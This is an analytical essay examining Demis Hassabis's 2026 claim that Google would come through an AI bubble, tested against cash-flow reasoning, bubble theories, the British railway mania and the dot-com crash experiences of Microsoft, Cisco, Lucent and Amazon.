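# Demis Hassabis's January 2026 argument that Google would survive an AI bubble bursting

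## What did Hassabis claim about Google and an AI bubble?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times (Heikkilä, Morris and Khalaf) that parts of AI investment looked "bubble-like" and that Google would come through if the bubble burst. He was speaking at Davos, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Switzerland. As an example of excess, he said some AI start-ups were raising billions of dollars in seed rounds, their first funding from outside investors, before they had a product. He thought "corrections in some parts of the market" might follow. He said of Google that "we will be fine", because it has an "amazing business" to which it can add AI features and from which it can get "more productivity". His warning was about prices, and he still called AI probably the most transformative technology ever invented.

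The interview had been published by Saturday 24 January, when a Dutch newspaper reported on it (Ground News, 2026). At the same meeting, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading AI chip seller, Nvidia, and Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, both played down the danger of over-investment. Hassabis acknowledged more risk in the market than they did, but argued that Google would avoid the worst of it.

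Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role* (2026), and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT caught Google off guard, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, according to Euronext. One reason for the merger, according to Hassabis in Fortune (2026), was that even Google did not have enough computing power for two teams that were each building the most advanced models.

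Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, and other parts of Google put them into products and collect most of the money. Hassabis calls his laboratory the company's "engine room", connected to Search, YouTube and Chrome. Alphabet, the publicly traded parent company, owns all of them. When Hassabis says that "we" will be fine, he means this whole group, which gets most of its income from businesses he has never run.

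Hassabis is no longer chief executive of Google DeepMind, the job he held when he spoke at Davos. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, would take over its daily running. Hassabis was still confident in the business. "We are the only company that has the full stack," he wrote in a memo reprinted in part in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), referring to everything from infrastructure and cloud computing to models and applications. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news, at a time when the laboratory's next flagship model was months behind schedule.

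### Bubbles, corrections and cash

A bubble is a period in which prices or investment run far above what later earnings can justify, and it usually ends in a sharp fall. Calling something a bubble is therefore partly a forecast of those earnings. A correction is a fall in prices or investment after a period of excess, and it may stay within one part of the market. Hassabis used "correction" in this sense, to mean that funding for start-ups could shrink while the big technology companies carried on.

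Whether a company can carry on depends on its cash. Capital expenditure is the money it spends on long-lived assets, which for Google means mostly data centres, servers and chips. Operating cash flow is the cash that its business brings in before that spending. Free cash flow is what remains:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

A hypothetical company whose business brings in $100 billion of cash a year could spend $60 billion on data centres and have $40 billion left to repay debt, reward shareholders or save. If it spent $120 billion, it would be $20 billion short and would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares. Its reported profit might still look healthy, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used. If the equipment lasts six years, a $120 billion purchase reduces each year's profit by only $20 billion, although the cash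 has already been spent. A company can therefore be very profitable and short of cash in the same year, so an executive who points to high profits has not shown that the company has enough cash.

### Two months of saying it

Hassabis had voiced doubts about AI investment before Davos. In an earlier interview with the same newspaper, Quartz reported, he compared the money pouring into AI to the hype around cryptocurrency and spoke of "maybe some grifting". He claimed that Google would be safe in a later interview, *Demis Hassabis on Gemini 3, world models, and the AI bubble*, when Heath (2025) asked him about the AI bubble just before Google released Gemini 3 that November. Hassabis answered that Google was in a strong position "to come out on top", whether the boom continued or gave way to "some retrenchment", meaning a cutback in spending.

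He gave a much fuller answer in December 2025, on Google DeepMind's own podcast, when Hannah Fry asked what would happen if there were a bubble and it burst. He said that a bubble is "not one binary thing" and that some parts of the AI business were probably in one. He pointed to start-ups that had barely begun work and were raising seed money at valuations of tens of billions of dollars, which he doubted could last. The big technology companies' valuations seemed different to him because there was "a lot of real business underlying that".

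His next words, in the transcript that Versolexis published, were "But it remains to be seen." Most press coverage omitted this caveat, so most readers saw his opinion about big technology companies without the hedge. ITPro's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of...* and Business Insider's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says some AI startups are wildly overpriced* both reported the "real business" remark without it.

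On the podcast he also said why a retrenchment would not hurt Google much. Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and it has "all these incredible Google products and the profits they make". He listed Search, Workspace, email, YouTube and Chrome as places to put Gemini. He said new products such as the Gemini app might become very valuable in time, but Google did not have to rely on them because "we can just power up our existing ecosystem."

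Hassabis did not explain how Google's chips would help in a slump, but the most likely reason is cost. A company that designs its own chips can fit them closely to the models it runs and buy fewer from Nvidia. This saves money, but Google's expenses are still very large because it has to pay a manufacturer to make the chips, as well as pay for the buildings and electricity they need.

In mid-January 2026, about a week before the Financial Times interview was published, Hassabis made the same argument on CNBC's podcast The Tech Download, drawing more on history. GMX's *DeepMind CEO admits AI 'might be in a bubble'* quotes him saying that overexuberance is "almost inevitable" once people see how much a technology will change, that a "reckoning" follows, and that "the things that are real will survive and flourish". He cited the internet as a precedent and said Google's range of businesses gave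 it protection. According to a summary of the episode, Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said his task was to make sure that Google was "in the right position to win either way". The podcast's hosts then argued that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on repeated fundraising, whereas Google, Microsoft and Meta have older, high-margin businesses that can absorb losses on AI.

Hassabis gave Alex Heath a second interview on the bubble during the Davos week, this time before an audience, and his answers complicate the first. Heath later published the second interview as *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*, and Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis Thinks Ads in Chatbots Are a Bad Idea* (2026) summarises it. Hassabis again called the giant seed rounds the clearest case of a bubble, reasonably arguing that a laboratory without a product has little except its researchers, who can leave.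 He called AI a "natural fit" for Google's cash-generating businesses, but he was less certain about data centre construction and acknowledged that the sums were "enormous". This admission is significant because Google's own money is going into data centres.

Hassabis's reasons hardly changed over these two months, but how much he promised did. Coming out on top, or winning either way, would mean that Google did better than its rivals, while being fine would only mean that it survived. The version the Financial Times printed is the most modest and the easiest to defend.

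### The argument in steps

Hassabis never set his case out formally. Put together from these interviews, it runs as follows:

1. The excess in AI investment lies mainly in start-ups.
2. Google's existing business makes enough money without the AI boom.
3. AI improves that business whatever investors do.
4. So Google survives if the bubble bursts.

Hassabis's remarks about big technology valuations and data centres show that he is least sure of the first premise. If the excess has spread to data centres, Google owns some of it. Google could still survive, because a company with a strong enough business can absorb the loss on a data centre that never pays for itself. So the first premise mainly affects how much Google would lose, and its survival depends on the second.

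The second premise depends on what "enough" has to cover. A business that easily covers its wages, rent and interest may not be able to pay for a vast building programme as well. "Without the AI boom" is also a stricter condition than it looks, because a company that sells computing power to AI start-ups gets part of its income from their investors, and that part would shrink if the investors left. Testing the premise means comparing what Google would earn without the boom with what it has promised to spend.

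The third premise rests on "more productivity", which could mean that Google's products earn more, for example because better answers keep people using Search or better-aimed advertisements fetch higher prices. It could also mean that staff get more done, so Google needs fewer hours of work for the same output. Hassabis seems to have meant the first, since he talked on the podcast about plugging AI into products. In a slump, extra advertising income would depend on advertisers who may be cutting their own budgets, whereas Google would largely control any savings on staff time. Either would raise operating cash flow only if the gain were larger than the cost of running the models.

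The third premise is still partly sound. A model that Google has already trained does not get worse when share prices fall, so after a crash Google could keep using Gemini in Search and its engineers could keep writing code with it. But training the next model would still require money.

The "either way" claim also overlooks timing. Stellar Moments' summary of the Davos conversation concludes that a boom and a bust would call for the same strategy from Google. That is roughly right for products, since a better Search is worth having in both cases, but it is wrong for capital expenditure. Google has to order chips and start buildings well before anyone knows whether demand will hold. It must still pay for a data centre ordered for a boom if a bust follows, so the more it spends to win in a continued boom, the more it could lose in a bust.

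### What "fine" could mean

Whether the conclusion is true depends on what Hassabis meant by "fine". There are three tests that Google might pass or fail:

1. Solvency: Google can pay its debts.
2. Continuity: Google can keep funding AI research and data centres.
3. Shareholder value: Google's shareholders avoid a large, lasting loss.

A company can pass the first test and fail the other two. It might pay every bill on time but stop building and dismiss half its researchers. It can also pass the first two and fail the third, because shares bought at the height of a boom can lose half their value and stay down for years while the company keeps hiring. A company that fails the first test usually fails all three.

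Within days of the interview, readers interpreted "fine" differently. In the Dutch report on Ground News, Hassabis expected his employer to be "largely unaffected", which would mean passing all three tests with little damage. Gavin Haynes, writing for UnHerd (2026) on 26 January, took the remark as a hint about who would survive. He imagined that Google would not only continue but, with its huge cash reserves, be the "last man standing" while challengers such as OpenAI and Anthropic faded or merged.

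Hassabis's remarks fit the first two tests best. He spoke as the head of a research laboratory, and on the podcast he described his job as making sure that Google came out of any bubble "very strong". A company that had stopped funding its research could hardly do that. He did not mention Alphabet's share price in any of these remarks, so it would be wrong to read them as a promise to shareholders.

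Hassabis's claim seems to contradict his boss, Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. In November 2025, Pichai told the BBC that if the AI bubble burst, "I think no company is going to be immune, including us". Computing's *Google chief warns of 'irrational' surges* reports that he also saw "elements of irrationality" in the boom. ITPro compared this with Hassabis's podcast answer and judged that one "runs counter" to the other.

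Hassabis's claim that Google would survive a burst mostly doesn't conflict with Pichai's claim that it would not escape harm. Both can be right if Google loses money, cuts some plans, sees its shares fall and keeps paying for its laboratory. Pichai seems to have expected something like this, since Molla's *Google's CEO on AI bubble* notes that he too believed his company would emerge stronger. The two men conflict only if "fine" includes the third test, because a burst that spared Alphabet's shareholders any serious loss would come close to the immunity Pichai ruled out. Neither put a number on the damage or said how bad a burst he had in mind, so "fine" and "not immune" can cover almost any outcome short of bankruptcy.

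Pichai's later position is harder to reconcile with either remark. On 18 February 2026 he appeared with Hassabis at an AI summit in India, where he said that AI spending was not a bubble and was new infrastructure, according to iTiger's *Google Executives Address AI Bubble Concerns*. Three months earlier Pichai had seen irrationality in the boom, and less than four weeks earlier Hassabis had called parts of it bubble-like. They may have been talking about different things, Pichai about data centres and Hassabis about seed rounds. In that case they agree on the first premise, though Hassabis has doubts about it, since he told Heath's audience at Davos that he was not so sure about the data centres.

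## Can AI be both overpriced and transformative?

Hassabis called AI "the most transformative technology probably ever invented" in the same interview in which he warned of a bubble. The two remarks are compatible because investors can overpay for a stake in a technology that transforms the world. It is harder to infer from AI being transformative that Google will be fine.

Hassabis had already said on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that AI was "overhyped in the short term" and "still underappreciated in the medium to long-term", Business Insider reported. He called the hype "almost an overreaction to the underreaction". When he and his co-founders started DeepMind, "no one believed in it", and 10 or 15 years later business seemed to talk about nothing else. This is a plausible account of how investors behave, but he gave no reason to confine it to start-ups, and people who feel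 they missed AI can buy Alphabet's shares far more easily than they can get into a seed round.

### What a share price depends on

A share price is roughly what investors will pay today for a company's future profits. In symbols:

value today = Σ (industry profit in year t × the firm's share of it) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and taking risk, and Σ means adding up the terms for all future years. The formula doesn't measure how much a technology changes people's lives. A price can be too high because the industry's profit turns out smaller than investors expected, comes later, or goes to another firm.

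In an invented example, ten AI firms are each valued at $150 billion, or $1,500 billion together, but their combined future profits are worth only $500 billion. Each price may look sensible alone. An investor who thinks a firm has a 30% chance of winning the whole market will pay 30% of $500 billion, which is $150 billion. But ten chances of 30% add up to 300%, and only one firm can win the whole market. Once investors notice this, the firms' combined value must fall by two thirds, even though the technology has worked as well as they expected.

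If one of the ten took all the profit, it would be worth $500 billion, more than three times its old price, and the other nine would be worth nothing. Hassabis expects Google to be something like that firm. The example shows that he could be right about both Google and the bubble, but it gives no reason to expect Google, rather than another firm, to be the winner.

A delay in profits can also reduce what an investment is worth. To investors who want a 10% annual return, a profit of $100 billion due in five years is worth about $62 billion today. If the same profit takes ten years to arrive, it is worth about $39 billion, more than a third less.

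The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Rivals copy a new product and compete on price, so customers get nearly all the benefit. At that rate, the makers of a technology that created $10 trillion of value would keep about $220 billion. The 2.2% is an average, and some firms keep far more, as Google has probably done with search. Still, the size of a technology's benefits is a poor predictor of the profits of the companies that sell it.

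### Why booms come before wide use

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, thinks that a financial boom and crash usually come before a new technology spreads widely. She divides each revolution into two periods of 20 to 30 years, as Wladawsky-Berger (2024) explains. In the "installation" period, entrepreneurs start many companies and investors back them more and more recklessly, until the bubble bursts and the economy stagnates. In the "deployment" period that follows, the technology becomes normal and industries stabilize around it. *Interviews and podcasts*, on Perez's website, calls this period a "Golden Age". Between the two periods, the crash forces governments to regulate and to steer capital back towards practical uses, according to Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework?* (2026).

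In Perez's account, a bubble does some good because it pays for infrastructure that cautious investors would have left unbuilt, which fits Hassabis's long-run optimism. But Perez worked from only a handful of revolutions, and where AI belongs among them is unclear. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* describes one reading, in which AI begins a new wave and is now in its speculative phase, with a crash still to come. AI could instead be a late product of the digital revolution that began in the 1970s, which would put it in a deployment period whose crash was the dot-com bust of 2000. The theory can't settle which reading is right until afterwards, and neither reading identifies which companies will own the infrastructure in the golden age.

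Perez's explanation relies on investors getting carried away. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, showed that shares could rise and fall in the same way even if investors made no mistakes. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A new technology starts small, and nobody knows how productive it will be. If it fails, the economy barely notices, so investors can protect themselves by holding many different shares. They demand little extra return for the risk.
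2. Good news arrives about the technology's productivity, and the shares of the firms using it go up.
3. As wide adoption becomes likely, the whole economy starts to depend on the technology. Investors can no longer spread the risk away, so they demand a higher return.
4. A higher required return lowers prices, and eventually it outweighs the good news.

This effect can be large. In the invented example above, raising the required return from 10% to 15% cuts the value of $100 billion due in ten years from about $39 billion to about $25 billion. In Pástor and Veronesi's simulation of a technological revolution, the new firms' market value rises fivefold and then halves. Older companies' value also rises and then falls, but by much less.

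They found a similar pattern in American railroads. Between June 1853 and October 1857, as it became clear that railroads would be widely adopted, their share prices fell 58.3%, while other shares fell 33.9%. After the dot-com crash, American productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004.

If this theory is right, AI shares could crash because AI is succeeding. It would also be very hard to identify a bubble in advance, since Pástor and Veronesi's pattern is visible only afterwards. This is partly because historians pick out the technologies that succeeded, and investors at the time couldn't know which ones would. That is a problem for anyone who confidently calls a bubble, including Hassabis. However, Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, tested the theory on the British railway mania of the 1840s and found little evidence for it.

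### The railway mania

The British railway mania is probably the best precedent for a boom in which investors were right about a technology and lost their money anyway. It began with good results. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, reports that the ten largest railways' passenger income rose 41% between 1843 and 1846, and low interest rates made their dividends attractive. Promoters rushed to propose new lines, and Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, in a country that had about 2,000 miles in service.

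Odlyzko (2010) records in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that railway construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's entire budget was about £50 million. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* puts the peak at 7% of GDP and half of all investment. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charlotte Brontë, whose shares rose from £50 to £120 and then fell to £20.

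Campbell followed the railways that were already running when the boom began, and compared them with large companies in other industries:

| | January 1843 | Railways' peak | End of 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established railways' shares (index) | 1,000 | 1,718 (August 1845) | 727 |
| Other companies' shares (index) | 1,000 | 1,152 (August 1845) | 1,042 |
| Established railways' dividends (% of money paid in) | 4.3 | 7.2 (July 1847) | 2.9 |

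The figures for the established railways matter most for Google because, unlike start-ups without a product, these companies had track, passengers and profits. Their shares still lost 58% from the peak and finished well below where they had started. New lines threatened to take their traffic, and they often responded by buying those lines, which earned less. A famine and a financial crisis also hurt them, so overbuilding does not explain the whole fall.

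Parliament approved roughly 8,000 miles of railway during the Railway Mania, and companies had built about 4,000 of them by the early 1850s. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) describes the result as "ruin for shareholders". Railways cost more to build and run than investors had expected, and fewer people used them than expected. Yet the technology did what its admirers hoped. In 1855 the Economist called the railways an honour to the country mechanically but "great failures" commercially.

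The forecasts of long-run demand for railways were not very wrong. In the 1840s most people on both sides of the argument thought Britain would need 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway, and the network did reach about 20,000 miles around 70 years later. Some of that was waste, since a study by Mark Casson, cited in Odlyzko (2016), found that 13,000 miles would have been enough. An investor in 1845 could have been broadly right about the scale of the railways and still have had to wait decades for the traffic.

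Railway spending also continued for years after share prices peaked in 1845, because investors typically bought a share with a small deposit and the company called for the rest as it built. Railway investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a poor return seemed better than abandoning it.

Scholars disagree about whether this was a bubble. Odlyzko calls it a "collective hallucination" because investors ignored reliable evidence that there would be too little traffic. Campbell compared railway shares with other shares in each of 417 weeks. Judged only on current dividends and risk, railway shares looked overpriced in between 31 and 110 of those weeks, depending on the method. The apparent overpricing disappeared when he also accounted for later dividend growth.

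But investors in 1845 could not know what dividends would be in 1847. Campbell's result shows that railway prices were consistent with other prices if investors foresaw the next few years, which is a weaker claim than that they had good reasons to buy. The fall in dividends to 2.9% is also strong evidence that later earnings did not justify the prices of 1845. The website *Railway Mania* offers a simpler explanation that fits both men's evidence: investors expected a few good years of profit to continue.

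Railway investors did better in the previous decade. In the mid-1830s they put about £70 million into British railways, and share prices collapsed early on. But by 1843 and 1844, those who had kept their shares were earning more than government bonds paid. Odlyzko thinks this may be the only giant investment mania that succeeded. A crash therefore doesn't prove that the money was wasted, though this success also helped persuade investors in the 1840s that railways always made a profit in the end.

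### AI in late 2026

The evidence that AI is transformative has grown since Davos. In January 2026, Kahn (2026) noted in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that advanced systems were already solving difficult equations and tackling unproved mathematical conjectures. In medicine, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind and is run by Hassabis, raised $2.1 billion in May. By October it had several candidate drugs for cancer and immune diseases in preclinical studies, and it planned to start its first human trial by the end of the year. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) reported these details in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

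Businesses have been slower to reorganise around AI. Cognizant, a technology services company, estimated in January that existing AI could add about $4.5 trillion to American labour productivity. Its chief executive told Kahn that most firms had not yet done the restructuring and retraining needed to achieve that gain. Cognizant sells help with this work, so its estimate may be generous, but a similar delay hurt investors in the railways.

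Hassabis, meanwhile, has become much more impatient. His forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, including the creativity of great scientists and artists. These are the dates he gave during 2026:

- **January:** "five to 10 years", with a 50% chance within the decade. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary.
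- **April:** very likely within five years, with computing power the main bottleneck.
- **June:** three to five years, give or take one. He expected ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.
- **October:** two to three years.

Hassabis gave the October forecast to Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). In nine months, his expected date for AGI had moved from between 2031 and 2036 to late 2028 or 2029. He does not seem to have lowered his standard for AGI. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, and in an earlier interview he had asked whether a system could come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time.

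That earlier interview is also a reason not to make too much of the trend. Hassabis had already said in it that AGI was "probably three to five years away". *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* presents this as somewhat surprising, since he had just listed the abilities that AI still lacked. His January forecast was therefore longer than one he had given before, and part of the later shortening only reversed that increase.

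The October forecast is harder to reconcile with his bubble warning than the January one was. If AGI was five to ten years away, investors who expected it immediately would be disappointed, so it made sense to call AI "overhyped in the short term". If it is two years away, they would not have long to wait, and data centres that looked premature in January would look better timed. But a company that built for 2028 and had to wait until 2035 would be in serious trouble.

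### From a transformative technology to Google's profit

If Hassabis is right that AI will change more than any earlier invention, demand for AI will be very large in the long run. But his conclusion about Google also depends on Google earning a good part of the profit in time to pay its bills.

Timing alone could cause a crash. Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync* describes a scenario in which AI becomes capable enough in 2032 and businesses adopt it fully in 2038, but investors want proof by 2028. The optimists would be right about the technology, but the money would still run out. Creative Strategies notes that optical fibre that looked wildly excessive in 2001 was in full use by 2010. Demand did catch up, but nine years is a long time for a company to pay interest on cable it isn't fully using.

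Too many data centres would also push down the price of computing. Google would gain as a user, since it could run Gemini in its products more cheaply, and lose as a seller, since its cloud customers would pay less. The claim that AI is transformative doesn't help determine which effect is larger, because that depends on how much of its computing power Google sells.

The investor Howard Marks, quoted by Business Insider, described a choice between a start-up that might be a "moonshot" and a great technology company for which AI could be "incremental but not life-changing". Google looks safe because it resembles the second kind. But if AI is the most transformative technology ever invented, it is hard to see why it would leave search advertising unchanged. Hassabis's argument therefore holds only if AI either leaves the way Google makes money intact or changes it in Google's favour.

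Hassabis's position is convenient for Google. The company sells AI and competes with start-ups for researchers and customers, so it gains if people believe that the technology is wonderful and that only its smaller rivals are overpriced. In UnHerd, Haynes dismissed his answer on the bubble as "mostly practiced blandishments" that exempted the big players, which comes close to accusing him of salesmanship.

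The claim that AI is both overpriced and transformative can be true even though it is convenient for Hassabis. Railways were both, so there is nothing suspicious about saying the same of AI. Hassabis also volunteered doubts, particularly about data centres, that a salesman would have kept to himself. I am wary only of his exemption for big companies, which is the part of his argument that most benefits Google and that the railway figures support least.

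Sincerity would not settle the matter. Charles Mackay, the author of a famous book on financial delusions, was editing a Glasgow newspaper at the height of the railway mania in October 1845 when he assured his readers that the boom was nothing like the South Sea Bubble of the previous century, because "With Railways the foundation is broad and secure." He was right about the railways, but by the end of November the shares of the established companies had fallen 18.5% from their peak, and they had much further to fall.

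## What happened to established firms when the dot-com bubble burst?

Hassabis cited the internet as a precedent when he argued that real businesses survive a crash. The dot-com bubble was a boom in internet and telecommunications shares in the late 1990s. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index of mostly technology companies, rose roughly 400% from the start of 1995 to 10 March 2000 and then fell nearly 78% by October 2002, according to Commoncog's *How Amazon Survived Dotcom Bust*. The dot-com bubble is a closer comparison for Google than the railway mania because at least one of the largest technology companies in 2000, Microsoft, earned most of its money outside the booming industry, while the established railways earned theirs within it.

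### Microsoft: profits from outside the boom

Microsoft is the best example in support of Hassabis's argument. Microsoft (2001) reported that in the year to June 2001 its revenue rose 10% and its operating cash flow rose by $2 billion to $13.4 billion. Nearly 90% of its $25.3 billion of revenue came from Windows, Office and other software and services for personal computers and company servers, which customers kept buying after the crash. It had no material long-term debt, and its cash and short-term investments grew from $23.8 billion to $31.6 billion in the year, even though it bought back 89 million shares.

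The crash still hurt Microsoft through its investments. The company wrote down their value by $4.8 billion, mainly because of its stakes in cable and telecommunications companies, and its net profit fell from $9.4 billion to $7.3 billion. A write-down lowers the recorded value of something a company has already paid for, so it uses no cash. Microsoft kept increasing its research budget and went on to launch Windows XP and the Xbox.

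Microsoft's shareholders did much worse. The company's published quarterly prices show that its shares fell 65%, from a high of $119.94 in late 1999 to a low of $41.50 a year later. They did not pass their old peak until 2016, nearly 17 years later, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft Shares Hit All-Time High*.

Microsoft's profits explain very little of that first fall. The company earned $1.70 per share in the financial year of the peak, and its share price fell from about 70 times that amount at the peak to about 24 times at the low.

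### Cisco: customers who were spending investors' money

Cisco sold the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. It was profitable and well run, and in March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company, worth more than $500 billion (Estrada, 2026, *Critical infrastructure for the AI era*). Unlike Microsoft, it depended heavily on the boom, because many of its customers were telecommunications and internet companies building networks with investors' money.

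Orders fell when that money ran out. Cisco reported sales of $6.5 billion for the quarter ending in October 2000 and $4.3 billion for the quarter ending in July 2001, a drop of a third in nine months. Its sales for the whole financial year still rose 18%, because the first half had been so strong.

Cisco had also prepared for the boom to continue. Some components had been scarce, so it had stockpiled them and committed to buying more. Demand then fell suddenly, and in the spring of 2001 Cisco took a charge of $2.25 billion for inventory it did not expect to use. It later reduced the charge by $187 million, partly because it settled some of the purchase commitments for less than it had expected.

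Cisco was never close to running out of money. In the year to July 2001, it reported a net loss of $1.0 billion, but its operations generated $6.4 billion of cash. Much of the loss came from charges that used little cash that year. After $2.3 billion of capital expenditure, it had about $4.1 billion of free cash flow. It held $18.5 billion of cash and investments and had no borrowing on its balance sheet. It cut about 6,000 jobs. Its research spending rose 45% to $3.9 billion, although that figure includes the months before the slump.

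By October 2002, Cisco's market value had fallen 88% from its peak, to about $60 billion. Its shares did not set a new record until December 2025, almost 26 years after the peak. In *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*, Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025) credit that recovery largely to spending on AI. If AI is also a bubble, Cisco's shares may fall again and take years to recover.

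### Lucent and Nortel: suppliers that lent to their customers

Lucent made equipment for telephone companies and owned Bell Labs, one of the world's most famous research laboratories. In its 1999 financial year it had revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Its net profit of $4.8 billion was more than twice Cisco's, so anyone judging by profits would have expected Lucent to be the safer company.

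Lucent had come to rely on vendor financing, lending customers the money to buy its products. Peterson wrote in *Vendor finance* that some of the boom's "biggest and most reckless lenders" were industrial companies rather than banks, and named Lucent and its Canadian rival Nortel among the suppliers that offered generous credit.

Suppose a supplier spends $60 million making equipment, sells it to a start-up for $100 million and lends the start-up the whole price. The supplier can report a profit of $40 million, although it has $60 million less cash. If the start-up then fails and the supplier recovers only $14 million, it has lost $46 million on the deal. It has also lost a customer, so its sales fall at the same time as its loans go unpaid.

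Nortel extended $150 million of credit to NETtel Communications, which went bankrupt, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, which implies a recovery of roughly 14%. Lucent committed $5.7 billion to customer credit in 2000, equal to about 15% of its 1999 revenue. Nortel had commitments of $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 and cut them to $2.8 billion within three months. Cisco had offered customers only $1.1 billion in financing by the time of eWeek's report, about 5% of its annual sales, and most of that was leases.

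Repayment of these loans depended on the customers raising more money. Jato, a start-up that sold fast internet connections, had a $50 million credit line from Lucent and wanted a bigger one to expand from 14 markets to 50. Its former chief executive told eWeek, in *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent*, that a larger credit line depended on Jato first going public or raising other substantial funds from investors. Jato abandoned its share sale when the market fell in April 2000, and later ran out of cash and closed.

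Lucent could survive the failure of any one borrower. When Winstar, a larger borrower, could not make its payments, Tech Monitor reported that the market thought Lucent "should be able to absorb the loss" and worried more about the other small companies that owed it money. That worry was justified because the borrowers all depended on the same investors and tended to fail together. Lending to many start-ups therefore reduced a lender's risk much less than it seemed to.

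Lazonick and March describe Lucent as "on the brink of bankruptcy" between 2001 and 2003. According to Treasury & Risk (2002), its new treasurer, Martina Hund-Mejean, spent nine months on the cash crisis and helped end it by reviving the company's credit lines and its relations with banks. By 2006 Lucent had shrunk to $8.8 billion in revenue and 29,800 employees, partly because it had sold some businesses and spun off others. At the end of that year it became a subsidiary of its French rival Alcatel.

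Lucent probably had problems besides vendor financing. Knowledge at Wharton reported that the company had been missing its own financial targets since late 1999, before the crash began. But the loans made a weak company much weaker at a time when few people wanted to lend to it. Its market value fell to barely a hundredth of its peak, according to *Optical Illusions*, a Publishers Weekly review of a book about the collapse.

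### Amazon: cash raised just in time

Amazon was a young company that had never made an annual profit, so by Hassabis's reasoning it should have failed. In 2000 it lost $1.4 billion on sales of $2.8 billion and ended the year with long-term debt of $2.1 billion. In February 2001, *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues* (Suria, 2001) predicted that the company would have trouble finding cash later that year. Amazon's shares fell 95% between December 1999 and October 2001.

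Amazon survived partly because it borrowed before the crash, and a few weeks' delay might have ruined it. On 16 February 2000, 23 days before the Nasdaq peaked, it completed a sale of €690 million of convertible notes, which are debt that the lender can exchange for shares (Amazon, 2000). It did not have to repay them until 2010. At the end of 2001 Amazon had $997 million in cash and securities, and without the notes it would have had less than half of that.

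Amazon's customers also mattered, because they were shoppers who paid with their own money and kept buying. Sales grew 13% in 2001. Amazon's *2001 Annual Report* shows that the company closed a warehouse and a call centre and reduced its loss to $567 million. Its shares took about ten years to regain their peak.

This case counts against the idea that a crash would put Google's unprofitable rivals out of business. An AI start-up that has just raised several billion dollars, and does not have to repay it soon, might last longer than one would expect from its losses.

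### What separated the outcomes

All four companies avoided bankruptcy, and all four imposed a large, lasting loss on shareholders who had bought at the top:

| | Cash and debt in 2001 | Solvency | Continuity | Shareholder value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $31.6bn cash; no material long-term debt | Passed easily | Passed | Failed: shares fell 65% and took nearly 17 years to recover |
| Cisco | $18.5bn cash and investments; no borrowing | Passed easily | Passed, with about 6,000 job cuts | Failed: market value fell 88%; shares took nearly 26 years to recover |
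| Amazon | $1.0bn cash and securities; $2.2bn long-term debt | Passed | Passed, with closures | Failed for about 10 years: shares fell 95% |
| Lucent | Cash crisis; relied on its banks | Barely passed | Failed | Failed: value fell about 99% and never recovered |

Neither debt nor dependence on the boom alone explains which firms did well. Amazon owed twice as much as it had in cash, but its lenders could not demand repayment for years. Cisco's customers were in much the same trouble as Lucent's, but Cisco could withstand losing a third of its sales because it had plenty of cash and had lent relatively little. Lucent was already short of money when its customers stopped buying from it and repaying it at the same time.

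Like Microsoft, Google gets most of its income from outside the boom. It also has some of Cisco's exposure, because it sells computing power to AI companies, and some of Lucent's, because it has guaranteed other companies' bills. How much these exposures matter depends on their size.

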